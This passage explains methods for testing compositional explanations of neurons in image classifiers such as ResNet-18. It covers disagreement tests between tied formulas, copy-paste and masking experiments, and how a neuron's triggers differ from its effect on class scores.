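The method doesn't prove how many roles a neuron has. A shared input may come from a neuron in the layer below that is itself polysemantic, and a single role can have different inputs, since a network may detect large and small rails through different neurons. In ResNet-18, the sum also has to include the contribution of the direct connection that carries values past some of the layers.

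### Finding inputs on which the formulas disagree

The most direct test is to find or make images on which the tied formulas give different answers and then record the neuron's activation. For A OR B and A OR C, these are images that contain B or C but not both, at places outside A. There are four possible results:

| Neuron fires on B | Neuron fires on C | Formula to report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A OR B OR C |
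| Yes | No | A OR B |
| No | Yes | A OR C |
| No | No | A |

"Fires" has to mean "fires more often than in comparable places without A, B or C". In the worked example, the neuron fires on only 9% of the pixels that B adds and 13% of those that C adds, compared with 0.5% of all pixels. Because these rates are low, testing only a few images could give the wrong answer. If each image counted as one observation with a 9% chance of activity, thirty images of B would show no activity about 6% of the time.

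One can first test neuron 45 with ordinary photographs. The formula that excludes outdoor garages predicts that the neuron will respond less to houses in garage scenes than to houses labelled as manufactured homes, and the other formula predicts the opposite. If the neuron responds about equally to both groups and to ordinary houses, neither exclusion belongs in the formula. If it responds less to both groups than to ordinary houses, it may be responding to something else that separates them from ordinary houses, such as the shape of the walls.

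Testing the ball-pit neuron requires artificial images. One could paste a ball pit into photographs of dining rooms and other rooms, and compare each result with the same photograph containing a different pasted object of similar size, since pasting anything into a photograph can change the neuron's activation. If "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" is right, the ball pit should raise the activation in other rooms but not in dining rooms. If "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" is right, the ball pit should raise the activation in both.

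The test should also include ball pits with flowers. Suppose the data contain all eight combinations of the three concepts except the two in which a ball pit is in a dining room, with and without flowers at the same location. Four rules then fit the data perfectly, because the neuron could fire in both missing cases, in neither, only in the one with flowers or only in the one without. The two published formulas cover only the first two possibilities.

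Testing every possible input to a tiny network rules out all but one of these input rules, but it may still leave several explanations of how the network works inside. Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed the possible explanations for small networks trained on simple logical functions and found that many incompatible ones fitted equally well. For instance, a network could detect "exactly one of A and B" by computing "A or B" and excluding cases with both, or by detecting "A without B" and "B without A" separately. Both methods give the same output for every input, so one would have to examine or change the values inside the network to learn which it uses.

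### Partial versions of the test

Mu and Andreas's image-editing ("copy-paste") experiments come close to this test. In the swimming-hole example, the blue water made neuron 483's formula false there, and several networks changed their classifications, which supports the idea that water colour affects their output.

But the experiment tested the networks' classifications, and most of the networks that changed their answer don't contain neuron 483. Colour may affect all of them because of a pattern in their shared training data. Recording neuron 483's activation before and after turning the water blue would test the neuron's formula. Turning the water red or green as well would show whether the neuron responds less to blue in particular or to any unnatural colour. The original experiment also didn't compare the formula with a close competitor, so it couldn't help choose between tied formulas.

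Another partial test is the label-masking score in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. The paper hides everything in an image except the areas that match the formula, then measures how similar the neuron's activations are to those on the full image. A score of 1 means the pattern of activity is unchanged. For the usual high activations in ResNet-18, three-concept formulas averaged 0.57 and single concepts 0.62.

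Most of the single concepts were scene labels, which cover the whole photograph, so masking hid nothing. That is probably why single concepts score higher, rather than because they describe the neurons better. The same bias would affect a tie between a scene label and an object, since masking with the scene label's formula would hide less. A fairer test would compare only images in which both formulas leave the same area visible.

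### What a neuron responds to and what it does

A formula describes when a neuron fires, but "role" can also mean the neuron's effect on the network's output. These can come apart. In ResNet-18, the network averages each last-layer neuron's activation over the image and multiplies it by a separate weight for each class. The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$$

where $\bar{a}_k$ is the average activation of neuron $k$. The weights are the same whatever made the neuron fire. If a neuron responds to castles and bathrooms and has a positive weight for "castle", a bathroom that activates it will also raise the score for "castle". Other neurons have to correct for this. So a last-layer neuron can have two separate triggers but only one pattern of direct effects on the class scores.

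The average also includes activations below the usual threshold. The study that introduced the five activation ranges tested their importance by masking one range at a time and counting how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, masking the highest changed 13.8%, and masking each of the other three changed between 11.6% and 12.9%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions.

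Even the mostly unspecialised lowest range therefore affects the output. However, the experiment didn't test removing the same amount of activation at random, so it's unclear how much of the effect depends on the concepts in each range.

A neuron can also respond to things irrelevant to its network's task. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* tested the bird-species network on ordinary scenes and objects. For the highest activations, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are unusually high for concepts unrelated to identifying birds. The formulas may correctly describe when the neurons fire on these images, but they don't explain how the neurons help distinguish bird species.

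One can test whether two triggers matter to the output by setting the neuron to zero on photographs of castles and, separately, on photographs of bathrooms, and recording how each class score changes. If this lowers the "castle" score on castle photographs but has almost no effect on bathroom photographs, both triggers may be real while only one is useful to the network. If the scores barely change in either case, the tied formulas may accurately describe a neuron that the network hardly relies on for those scenes.
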